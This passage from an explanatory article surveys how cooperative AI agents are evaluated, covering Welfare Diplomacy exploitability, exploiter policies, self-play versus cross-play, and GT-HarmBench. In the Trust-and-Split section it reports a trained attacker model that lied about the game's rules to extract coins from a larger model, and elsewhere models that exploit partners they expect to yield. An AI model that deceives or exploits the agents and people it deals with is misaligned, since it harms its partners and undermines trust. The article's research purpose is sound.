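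Welfare Diplomacy also requires more than a matrix game, in which choosing "cooperate" can be enough for a perfect result. Powers that disarm in the first Winter but never take a neutral center score at most 3.13, or 65% of the maximum. To do better, they must divide the 12 neutral centers and disband their units early. Agents seem to have used messages to do this, because they scored much lower without them, and a fixed habit of disarming wouldn't explain that drop.

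Tilli points out that the more complicated a scenario is, the harder it becomes to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. But a long game also leaves more evidence to examine. France's score didn't show why it left Spain and Portugal unclaimed, but its messages suggest that it was trying to reassure its neighbors. Long and Teplica caution that a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones, so researchers would still need to change the prompt or the incentives and see whether France takes the two centers.

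## Does a high self-play score mean an agent can withstand a defector?

Two agents can earn the same self-play score even if only one of them would withstand a defector. Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds and know when it will end. One agent always cooperates. Another plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its opponent's previous move.

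| Points per round | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Score against a copy | 3 | 3 |
| Score against constant defection | 0 | 0.9 |
| Most that an opponent can gain by deviating | 2 | 0.2 |

Against constant defection, tit-for-tat gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. An opponent facing the unconditional cooperator does best by defecting every time, which earns it 5 points a round instead of 3. Against tit-for-tat, the opponent's best plan is to defect only in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate, for an average of 3.2 points a round.

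Copies of tit-for-tat never defect against each other, so they never retaliate. In self-play, they behave exactly like copies of an agent that always cooperates, even though only tit-for-tat would retaliate against a defector. Running more games wouldn't reveal this difference, because self-play tests an agent only in situations that its own copies bring about.

### Measuring the temptation to defect

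Exploitability is the most a player can gain by changing its policy while everyone else's stays the same. For the two agents above, it is 2 and 0.2 points per round, respectively. A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when its exploitability by single players is zero.

An agent can have zero exploitability and still cooperate badly. Two constant defectors have an exploitability of 0, but they score only 1 point a round. In this game, any pair that cooperates has an exploitability above 0. Defecting always scores higher in the last round, so cooperating in the ninth round can't secure cooperation in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

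Exploitability also measures the attacker's gain, which can be very different from the victim's loss. A constant defector averages only 1.4 points against tit-for-tat, less than half what it would get by cooperating, yet tit-for-tat's score drops from 3 to 0.9. Tit-for-tat's retaliation would deter a selfish opponent that understood the game, but it can't prevent losses to one that defects regardless.

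### The Exploiter policy

Nobody can calculate the best deviation in a game as large as Diplomacy, so Mukobi and colleagues built an attacker and measured how much it gained. Their Exploiter starts by playing peacefully, as GPT-4 does. It switches to a policy trained for conquest when the other powers have ten or fewer units left between them or after three years, whichever comes first. When an exploiter holds more than ten centers or two years remain, it returns to GPT-4's peaceful play so that it can disband its army and collect Welfare Points. Prompting a language model to exploit the others had worked much less well.

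The conquest policy comes from Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. They trained a neural network to imitate human players, then repeatedly searched for moves that did well against a mixture of its earlier versions and trained it to choose those moves. They built the policy for ordinary Diplomacy without messages, and it does not account for Welfare Points.

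Mukobi and colleagues also considered coalitions, groups of players that deviate together. Their estimate is:

Exploitability = max over coalitions C of [ min over members i of C of (uᵢ when C exploits − uᵢ in self-play) ]

Suppose France and Russia gain 4 and 1 points a year by exploiting together, while England and Turkey gain 2 each. A coalition's score is the minimum of its members' gains, because a player has no reason to join unless it profits too. France and Russia therefore score 1, and England and Turkey score 2. The final value is the maximum of these scores, 2, because one profitable coalition is enough to upset the peace. A lone exploiter's score is its own gain.

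The researchers tried England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey as lone exploiters. They also tried five pairs of exploiters, pairing powers that don't border each other because they didn't expect two exploiters to coordinate their attacks well.

A single exploiter profited from the other players' disarmament. With two exploiters, the estimate fell even though together they conquered more of the map, because they had to share the conquests and the formula counts only the less successful partner's gain. For example, if a lone exploiter gains 4 points a year and a pair gain 3 and 2, the estimate drops from 4 to 2 while the combined gain rises from 4 to 5. So the lower estimate doesn't mean that the other players coped better with two exploiters.

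### How GPT-4's copies responded

Mukobi and colleagues published excerpts from two games in which the exploiters did especially well against GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have done worse in these games than it typically does. In one, Germany was the exploiter, and by the spring of the fifth year it had captured an English home center and built three new units. England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartening to see powers like Germany honoring their non-aggression pacts. France ordered its only unit, in Marseilles, to hold and told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing.

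That Winter, after Germany had also taken a French home center, Austria called German aggression worrying and admitted that disbanding its only unit was risky, but it disbanded the unit anyway.

France and Russia were the exploiters in the other game. Germany left Munich empty with French units next to it because it expected its allies to provide enough support if anyone attacked. It never asked them for a joint defense, even after France moved into Munich. Austria responded to the loss of Budapest by disbanding a fleet and urging everyone else to disarm. After Russia had captured every Turkish center, Turkey still described disbanding all its units as a success in its reasoning.

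These copies left threatened centers unguarded, misread hostile moves as friendly, and didn't organize a collective response when they recognized a threat. These weaknesses hadn't lowered GPT-4's self-play score, because its copies never attacked one another. The all-Exploiter games also don't test how peaceful players handle a single attacker, because every player in them turns to conquest.

### How reliable the estimate is

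Each set of exploiters played only one game against each model. Mukobi and colleagues compared an exploiter's score in that game with the same power's average score over five self-play games. The confidence intervals account only for variation in the self-play scores, so they understate the uncertainty, as the researchers acknowledge.

Taking the maximum of five single-game results also tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose exploiting brought no gain on average for any of the five powers, but luck gave each estimate a standard deviation of 1 point a year. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest estimate would average about 1.2 points a year. Luck alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4's losses, given how it behaved in the transcripts, but it could easily distort comparisons between models.

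Apart from this sampling error, the method gives only a lower bound on true exploitability. The Exploiter isn't tailored to the model it faces, and its timing follows fixed rules, so a better attacker might gain more, possibly much more. Anthony and colleagues played one copy of a trained agent against six copies of another. Across their three main training methods, the single agent averaged at most 15% of the available score, compared with the 14% each of seven identical agents would average. But when they built attackers for specific targets, the strongest won 48% of the time.

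A positive estimate doesn't always mean that the other players lost anything, either. If seven wary powers each keep one unit per center, they all score 0. A power that safely disbands a unit then gains a point a year without taking anything from its neighbors, and the formula would count that gain as exploitation. Reporting the other players' losses alongside the exploiter's gain would distinguish a group that is easy to attack from one that is merely inefficient.

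### Why early disarmament depends on punishment

Mukobi and colleagues' Theorem 1 is the earlier result about the toy map, where every player holds two centers with one unit and disbands it in an agreed Winter. It helps explain what GPT-4's copies lacked. Each player earns 1 point a year before the agreed Winter and 2 points a year from then on. If the game lasts T years and the players disarm in year k, each finishes with

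(k − 1) + 2(T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1

Every year of delay therefore costs each player a point.

Waiting until the last Winter to disband is the easiest agreement to enforce. Everyone still has a unit until then, so nobody can capture an occupied center alone. The only tempting deviation is to disband early, but two other players can then seize the deviator's empty centers, so three players are enough to enforce the agreement.

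Under an earlier agreement, a player can secretly build a second unit in the Winter when it agreed to disband its only one, then capture two undefended centers the next year. The others then have to rebuild, and in some positions they must order two units into the same empty province so that both fail to enter and the deviator's unit can't retreat there.

Whether the deviator gains from the attack depends on how much time is left. The table shows a ten-year game in which the deviator disbands its units over the next two Winters, or all at once if the game is about to end. Points are counted from the agreed Winter.

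| Agreed Winter | Points for keeping the agreement | Points for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| Year 8 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Year 9 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

If the players agree on year 7, the other players have time to take back everything the attacker took, and if they agree on year 9, the game ends before the attacker can come out ahead. Year 8, the third from last, is the theorem's one exception (k = T − 2).

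Even in the other years, the threat of punishment may not be credible. A punisher loses a point every Winter for each unit it keeps, so it might prefer to leave the fighting to others. A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each policy to be a best response in every situation that could arise, including after an attack. Mukobi and colleagues note that their equilibria don't necessarily meet this stricter condition.

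GPT-4's copies disarmed early, as in the theorem's most rewarding agreements, but had no working threat to protect them.

Binding contracts would reduce the need for punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 3 points. The defector then gets 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 whatever the other player does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation among language models and found that contracts worked best, along with mediators that choose moves for the players who delegate to them. Promises in Welfare Diplomacy aren't binding, so its players have to deter attacks themselves.

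### Training agents to attack and to resist

No published study appears to have run the Exploiter against newer models. The closest recent work uses simpler games, but it trains the attackers against their targets instead of scripting them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) introduced a two-player game called Trust-and-Split, in which players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. Each player sends a message, then both propose how many coins to take. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. The players earn the most together when they reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to whoever values it more, which earns each of them 50 points a round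 on average.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Reinforcement learning makes choices more likely when they lead to higher rewards. Agents rewarded for their own points learned to reveal their hands honestly and then claim all the coins, while agents rewarded for both players' points learned to cooperate. The researchers trained a third group with a method called Advantage Alignment.

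| How the agent was trained | Score with a copy | Score against a defector | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| For its own points (the defector) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The unconditional cooperators had the highest self-play score and the lowest score against a defector. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting against them gains only 0.7 points, while its partner loses 32.4, almost two-thirds of its score. The attacker's gain is therefore an incomplete measure, since an exploitability estimate based on this defector would be close to zero. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the defector earned 11.6 points less than the agent's copies earned with each other.

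Advantage Alignment works by changing which actions the training reinforces. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. In simplified form, Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage now + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

The sum gives recent rounds more weight, and β controls the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, this term reinforces actions that help the other player, and if it has been doing badly, actions that hurt them. The trained agents behave much like tit-for-tat, punishing greedy proposals and then returning to cooperation when the other player does.

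Piche and colleagues then trained new attackers against fixed opponents. One attacker, also based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, started to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both targets used low reasoning effort, so the results may not apply to these models when they reason for longer. Attackers trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the highest reward.

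The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. Advantage Alignment agents exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, which a competitor might not share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) looks for a way to sustain cooperation and resist exploitation when an agent learns only from its own reward.

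### Retaliation by newer models and in larger groups

Some newer models retaliate without special training. Affonso measured how often models cooperated right after an opponent had cooperated or defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 92.8% and 4.5%, which is close to tit-for-tat. For Gemini 3 Pro, they were 77.5% and 2.8%. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so an opponent could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

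Claude Opus 4.6's results in Affonso's games don't show that it could defend itself in Welfare Diplomacy. In Affonso's games, the prompt lists every previous move, so a defection is obvious, and retaliating takes a single choice. A Diplomacy player has to recognize an attack while the attacker is still sending friendly messages, and it needs units nearby to respond.

Retaliation can also destroy cooperation in a group. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports experiments that added one or more hostile agents to groups of language models. A single hostile agent reduced the measured rate of group cooperation to zero in all three sets of models tested. GPT-4o switched permanently to defection, or defected from the start, in all 27 of its trials with one hostile agent. This limits its own losses but also punishes innocent members of the group. Qwen usually kept cooperating, which leaves it open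 to further exploitation.

Selfish strategies can spread through a group even if nobody intends to sabotage it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to favor either the group or themselves. They then simulated users who copied the model and instructions of peers with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low. Players in these games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't punish a particular defector. This is easier in Welfare Diplomacy, because everyone can see which power has captured a center and respond to that power directly.

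## Does cooperating with copies predict cooperating with other agents?

An agent can do badly even with partners that are not trying to exploit it. Two agents may both want an agreement, and each may easily reach one with its own copy, but they can still fail to reach one with each other because they expect different agreements.

A table of all possible pairings has a row and a column for each agent, and each cell gives the score when the row agent plays one side of a game and the column agent plays the other. Self-play fills only the diagonal, which for 15 agents is 15 of the 225 cells.

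*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran a tournament in which ten models played each other across 22 social games. It left out self-play because a model's score depends on whom it plays. But the tournament records which player scored higher, so it can't replace a measure of welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players tie whether they both always cooperate or both always defect.

### Two good agreements

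Suppose two players must each name one of two agreements without talking. One agreement gives the first player 3 points and the second player 2, and the other gives them 2 and 3. If the players name different agreements, both get 0. One agent always names the first player's favorite, whichever player it is, and another always names the second player's favorite. The table shows root Nash welfare for each pairing, with disagreement points of 0.

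| | Partner names first player's favorite | Partner names second player's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent names first player's favorite** | 2.45 | 0 |
| **Agent names second player's favorite** | 0 | 2.45 |

Both stubborn agents get the best possible self-play score, √(3 × 2) = 2.45, but the worst possible score when they play each other. An agent that tossed a coin would average 1.22, whether it played its copy or either stubborn agent. Each stubborn agent would do better with the coin-tosser than with the other stubborn agent, even though the coin-tosser has a lower self-play score.

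Welfare Diplomacy can pose the same problem. In the earlier toy game, from Mukobi and colleagues' Theorem 2, two of the seven players border the same neutral center, and the other five each have one to themselves. In both equilibria, one of the two neighbors takes the shared center, the other stays at home, and everyone disbands in the first Winter.

The player that takes the center earns 2 points a year, and the player that stays at home earns 1. Root Nash welfare is 1.81 whichever player takes it. If both try to take the center, their units block each other. If both then disband their units, each earns 1 point a year and root Nash welfare is 1.64. If both keep their units for the rest of the game, hoping for another chance, they earn nothing and root Nash welfare is 0.

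Copies of a model could avoid this clash by following a shared rule, such as giving the center to the power that comes first in the alphabet. Another model might give it to the power that asked first. Either rule works well in self-play, but they can conflict when the two models play each other. On the full map, Mukobi and colleagues expect such problems in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey may disagree over who should get Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

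### Disagreeing about what is fair

Agents can also clash because they apply different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* defines normative disagreement as a difference over the principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone, and represents those principles as welfare functions.

Suppose one agreement gives two players 6 and 1, and another gives them 3 each. An agent that maximizes the sum will insist on the first, because its total is 7 instead of 6. An agent that maximizes the product or the minimum will insist on the second. Each agent would make the same choice whichever player it was, so neither is just favoring itself. Each reaches an agreement when paired with its copy, but when the two are paired with each other, they fail to agree and get nothing.

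Sharing a principle doesn't always help agents coordinate. In the game where the payoffs are either 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, the two agreements tie on the sum, the product and the minimum, so agents that agree on any of these measures still need a way to break the tie.

Purely cooperative games and simple social dilemmas don't produce normative disagreement, so a benchmark limited to those games can't detect it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, agents who want to cooperate have one obvious way to do it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* reports that typical learning algorithms for inducing cooperation fail when several cooperative equilibria compete.

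As a remedy, the paper proposes norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. If the two-agreement game were repeated, an adaptive agent could start with its own favorite and switch after a mismatch, so it would reach an agreement with either of the stubborn agents by the second round. But a partner that knew this could insist on its own favorite every time and get 3 points a round while the adaptive agent got 2. Norm-adaptive policies increased cooperation in the paper's experiments, but they didn't remove the tradeoff between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit.

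### Private conventions from training

Researchers saw this problem in agents trained to play games before they studied it in language models. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, have a limited supply of hints, and share a score of up to 25. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* that earlier trained agents scored about 24 in two-player self-play but did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

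Agents that train only with copies can develop a private code. In a card game, a hint about red cards might come to mean "discard your oldest card", which only a partner that learned the same code would understand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by randomly relabeling interchangeable features of the game, such as card colors, during training, so that an agent can't rely on an arbitrary meaning for red. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found a related problem in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where agents that had trained with copies worked much less well with people than with copies.

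In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained two agents to play ordinary Diplomacy without messages. Both agents were trained by the same method, without records of human games, but from different random seeds. When one copy of either agent joined six copies of the other, it averaged only 3.2% or 7.5% of the available score, depending on which agent was outnumbered. Equal performance would have given it 14.3%.

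The likely cause is that allies in Diplomacy must match their orders exactly. If one player orders a unit to support an attack on Munich and its ally attacks Berlin instead, the support is wasted. Each agent had apparently learned workable expectations that the other didn't share.

Human data made agents more compatible with one another. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human games. It averaged 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had also learned from human games, while the agent trained from scratch averaged 11.0%. But a lone SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six copies of the agent trained from scratch, so that agent wasn't simply weak.

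Ordinary Diplomacy is zero-sum, so these figures show who benefited from the mismatch but can't measure harm to the group as a whole. Self-play would not have revealed the mismatch, because seven identical agents average 14.3% each however well they play.

### A full table for language models

Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may share more conventions than agents trained from scratch. GT-HarmBench includes a complete table of results for 15 models paired with one another.

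Cobben and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 identified 604 entries that involved strategic choices by more than one party and matched them with six types of two-player game. It then wrote a story for each match and filtered out the ones that seemed unrealistic or didn't fit the intended game, leaving 1,535 scenarios.

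In one prisoner's dilemma, the defense minister of a mid-sized country must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development, while a rival country faces the same choice.

The model under test reads the story from one side and recommends an action, then does the same for the other side in a separate query. It receives no messages and isn't told who is advising the other party. The pair of answers counts as a success if it gives the highest possible total payoff. On average, models succeeded in self-play in 61% of scenarios. The table shows the success rate for each game and the average change when each model plays with the other 14.

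| Game | Scenarios | Self-play success | Change in cross-play, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | −12.8 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | −0.9 |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | −6.7 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | −7.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | +5.9 |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 0 |

In a stag hunt, both players do best if both take a risky joint option, but a player who takes the risk alone does worst. In the coordination game, the players only have to make the same choice. In battle of the sexes, they want to match but have different favorites, as in the two-agreement example. Random choices would match half the time, so the models' 47% is slightly worse than chance.

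These results use the sum of payoffs, but using Nash welfare would hardly change them, because the best outcome differs between the two measures only in some of the Chicken scenarios. Average success in that game is 74% under Nash welfare and 77% under the sum.

### Who pays for mixed partners

Cobben and colleagues needed no new games to fill in the cross-play cells. Since no query mentions the other player's identity, they could combine one model's answer for the first side with another model's answer for the second. Among answers that their program could read, average success was 63% in self-play and 57% in cross-play. (The 61% figure for self-play counts unreadable answers as failures.)

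The 6-point average hides large differences between models, as these seven examples show.

| Model | Success with copies | Success with other models | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 67% | −20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 64% | −16.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 59% | −4.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 51% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46% | 49% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 43% | 47% | +4.5 |
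| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35% | 39% | +3.9 |

Scores fell most in cross-play for the models that cooperated most in self-play, mainly because of the prisoner's dilemma, where a single defector is enough to prevent mutual cooperation. Across all 15 models, the correlation between a model's self-play score and its change in score from self-play to cross-play was −0.98. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop but was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher in cross-play than in self-play and was the worst partner for 14.

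The 15 models rank in almost the same order in cross-play as in self-play, but their scores span 28 points instead of 53. Part of the agreement in ranking is automatic, because the same answers produced both sets of scores.

Live games could turn out differently, because models respond to information about a partner. In separate tests of ways to improve outcomes, Cobben and colleagues told both models in a game of Chicken that the other had promised to swerve. The models often went straight to take advantage of a partner they expected to give way, and the crash rate rose from 6% to 26%. It rose to 38% when both models were told that a binding contract committed the other to swerve.

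The wording of a scenario also affects how good a partner a model is. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate by 10.6 points on average and raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 points. Some models barely changed, while others lost 15 to 30 points. Removing the stories had a stronger effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 achieved mutual cooperation in 98% of scenarios with the stories and in none with only the payoffs. Without the stories, it would have been no better a partner in that game than Grok 4.1 Fast.

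### Why mixing hurts in some games and helps in others

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose one agent cooperates with probability p and another with probability q, whoever their partner is. If a game succeeds only when both players cooperate, the first agent succeeds with its copy with probability p² and the second with probability q². Together, they succeed with probability pq. The average of their self-play scores exceeds their cross-play score by

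(p² + q²)/2 − pq = (p − q)²/2

The average is lower in cross-play than in self-play whenever the agents cooperate at different rates, even though neither agent treats strangers worse than copies.

The effect reverses when exactly one player must give way. If p and q are now the probabilities that the first and second agents insist on their own favorites, two copies of the first agent succeed with probability 2p(1 − p). The mixed pair succeeds with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which exceeds the average of the two self-play scores by (p − q)².

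The table applies these formulas to an agent with a 90% chance of making a given choice and another with a 50% chance. The choice is to cooperate in the first row, to name a particular option in the second, and to insist on one's own favorite in the third.

| What success requires | Two copies of the 90% agent | Two copies of the 50% agent | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 81% | 25% | 45% |
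| Both name the same option | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Exactly one gives way | 18% | 50% | 50% |

GT-HarmBench's averages follow the same pattern. When models play other models instead of copies, the averages fall in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the coordination game, but rise in battle of the sexes. Cobben and colleagues attribute the rise to copies each insisting on their own favorite outcome. GPT-5.2 agreed with its copy in 40% of the battle of the sexes scenarios and did 22 points better with other models.

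Different models can also coordinate because they share a habit. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in the coordination game, self-play success fell by 10.5 points on average, which suggests that models had relied partly on which option came first. Two models from different companies can match in the same way if both favor the first option.

### What happens when models play live

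Results in live games can differ from this arithmetic because players see what their partners do. Ramesh and colleagues mainly tested Hanabi models in self-play but also tried one kind of mixed team. They chose two models with clearly different self-play scores, and both had to keep track of the game themselves. Averaged over teams of two to five players, o4-mini scored 11.3 out of 25 with its copies, and Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 with its own. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between.

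Replacing one of five o4-mini players with Grok 3 Mini, a stronger player, raised the score by about 1.7 points. If the models had relied on incompatible codes, the change could have lowered the score. Researchers had seen worse results with earlier trained agents, whose scores could fall sharply with a new partner.

Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They tested only two models and never put more than one Grok 3 Mini in a mixed team. Hanabi also avoids bargaining problems, because every player receives the same score. Root Nash welfare therefore equals the team's score, and players have no reason to disagree about which outcome is best. Success in Hanabi doesn't show that the same models would settle a territorial dispute, such as one over Bulgaria.

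Adding a different model had a much worse effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play 50 rounds with the same payoffs as the earlier example. When asked to answer without reasoning first, the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) always cooperated with their copies, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected against its own.

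The three larger models also cooperated with one another in every round. But in all six pairings of a larger model with Llama-3-8B, counting each seat order separately, both players defected in almost every round. The average results imply that neither player typically cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds.

| Pairing | Approximate points per round for each player | Root Nash welfare |
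|---|---|---|
| Any two of the larger models | 3, 3 | 3 |
| A larger model and Llama-3-8B | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of Llama-3-8B | 1, 1 | 1 |

Unlike the Hanabi teams, the mixed pairs did about as badly as copies of the weaker cooperator. The larger models were right to stop cooperating with a partner that almost always defected. Self-play had shown that they could cooperate, but it couldn't have shown how quickly they would stop.

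Their cooperation also depended on the prompt. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before choosing, it defected against its copy almost every time. Without that reasoning, replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced the larger models' self-play cooperation rates from 100% to between 36% and 52%. The agreement between different models may therefore have come from a similar response to the word "Cooperate", with little reasoning about the partner.

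The same four models played battle of the sexes in 12 ordered pairings of different models. When they answered without reasoning first, 11 of these pairings settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favorite, even though the second player knew that the other option would give it a higher payoff. These models seem to have shared a convention, unlike the two stubborn agents in the earlier example, which failed because they had opposite conventions. The first player's favorite was also the first option listed, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos couldn't determine whether the models chose it because the first player preferred it or because it was listed first.

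### Do gains from self-play carry over to people?

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested whether practice with copies of itself prepares a model to work with people. It used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that each player values privately. The players exchange messages, then separately submit the division they want. Both get zero if their proposals don't match.

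In the original version, each player tries to maximize the value of its own items. Liao and colleagues also created a fully cooperative version in which both players receive the combined value of both players' items. For each version, they had GPT-3.5 play 500 games with a copy of itself, then trained the model on the conversations with above-average scores. They repeated this for up to ten rounds and recruited 60 people through an online work platform to play with the resulting models.

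| Version of the game | With a copy, before training | With a copy, after training | With people, before training | With people, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Each player for itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Scores with copies became 14 to 17 times as high, and scores with people 2.5 to 6 times as high. These multiples understate how well the gains transferred. In the cooperative version, the model's best score with people was only half a point below its score with a copy. The multiple for people was smaller mainly because the untrained model already scored 4.6 with them.

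Scores with people peaked at 11.6, though, and had started to fall before the tenth round. After all ten rounds, the model reached a valid agreement in 91% of cooperative games with its copy and 64% of those with people. Liao and colleagues attribute part of this difference to human error. The model reached a Pareto-efficient deal in about 90% of games with a copy and 38% with people, so its self-play results greatly overstated how well it would do with people.

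Much of what the model learned was basic. Before training, it made errors such as invalid proposals in 56% of cooperative games, and afterward in fewer than 1%. These improvements should help with almost any partner. The researchers found little sign that it had learned high-level negotiating tactics. Models trained on a strictly competitive version of the game became better at reaching agreements with their copies but didn't improve against GPT-4.

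### Is a self-play score an upper bound?

GT-HarmBench argues that a model that can't coordinate with itself will almost certainly fail to coordinate with a competitor. If this is right, a self-play score is an upper bound on how well a model cooperates with others, and a low score is enough to predict failure. The idea is plausible because a copy should be the easiest partner to understand.

They caution that self-play understates how often models miscoordinate in mixed groups, so results with other models should be worse. This and the 6-point average drop in cross-play both fit the idea that self-play results are an upper bound.

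But the upper bound doesn't hold for every model. Five of the 15 did at least slightly better with other models than with their copies, and in battle of the sexes 11 did. Two copies that both insist on their own favorite fail every time, however easy they are to predict, but either would coordinate immediately with a partner that gives way.

The bound holds in one limited case. If success requires both players to cooperate, and they do so at fixed rates p and q, a mixed pair's success rate is pq, which lies between the self-play rates p² and q². The more cooperative agent's self-play score is therefore an upper bound for the pair, and the less cooperative agent's score is a lower bound. An agent does better with a more cooperative partner than with a copy of itself, and worse with a less cooperative one.

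A more competent partner can also raise a model's result. Before training, two copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games in the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, because they invented items, lost track of what the items were worth or submitted proposals that didn't match. People playing with the same model reached one in 32.7% of games, partly by telling it what to propose. When each player pursued its own interest, people had less reason to help, and the untrained model scored poorly with them too.

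## What should be measured alongside self-play Nash welfare?

An evaluation needs mixed games as well as self-play. Nash welfare alone can't score mixed games, because it describes the whole group and doesn't show which member caused the result.

Suppose one power in Welfare Diplomacy earns 8 points a year and the other six earn 1 each. Root Nash welfare is the seventh root of 8, or about 1.35, which doesn't show which power the agent under test played or how it behaved. If the agent earned the 8, it may have conquered its neighbors. If it earned 1, it may have been a victim, or a bystander that failed to help.

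### Giving credit to one agent

Researchers can learn more by reporting the agent's payoff separately from its partners' payoffs, then comparing both with the payoffs when a different agent takes the same seat. In these hypothetical games, copies of one model always fill six of the seats.

| Who takes the seventh seat | Its points per year | Points for each of the other six | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
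| Another copy of the same model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent A | 3 | 4 | 3.84 |
| Agent B | 8 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Agent C | 1 | 3.5 | 2.93 |

Agent A earns as much as the copy it replaced, and its partners earn more. Agent B earns 5 points more than the copy did, but each of its partners earns 2 points less. Agent C earns a third of what the copy earned, but root Nash welfare hardly changes because its partners earn slightly more.

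Replacing one agent to measure its contribution can give misleading credit when agents depend on each other. Suppose two agents must both help to produce 6 points, and the replacement policy never helps. Replacing either agent loses all 6 points, so each seems to deserve full credit. But if both have been replaced, restoring only one gains nothing, so neither seems to deserve any.

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group. Here it gives each agent 3 points. *MACIE* (2025) applies the Shapley value to AI agents by letting some of them follow their own policies while the rest follow a baseline policy. With seven players, the full calculation needs results for 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

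An agent's measured effect also depends on what replaces it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that the agents outside the chosen group do whatever makes a bad outcome least likely, rather than follow a fixed baseline. A power might look responsible for a war when researchers compare it with a peaceful script, but not when they compare it with an aggressive model. Any claim about an agent's effect should therefore name the agent or policy that replaced it.

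### Fixed test populations

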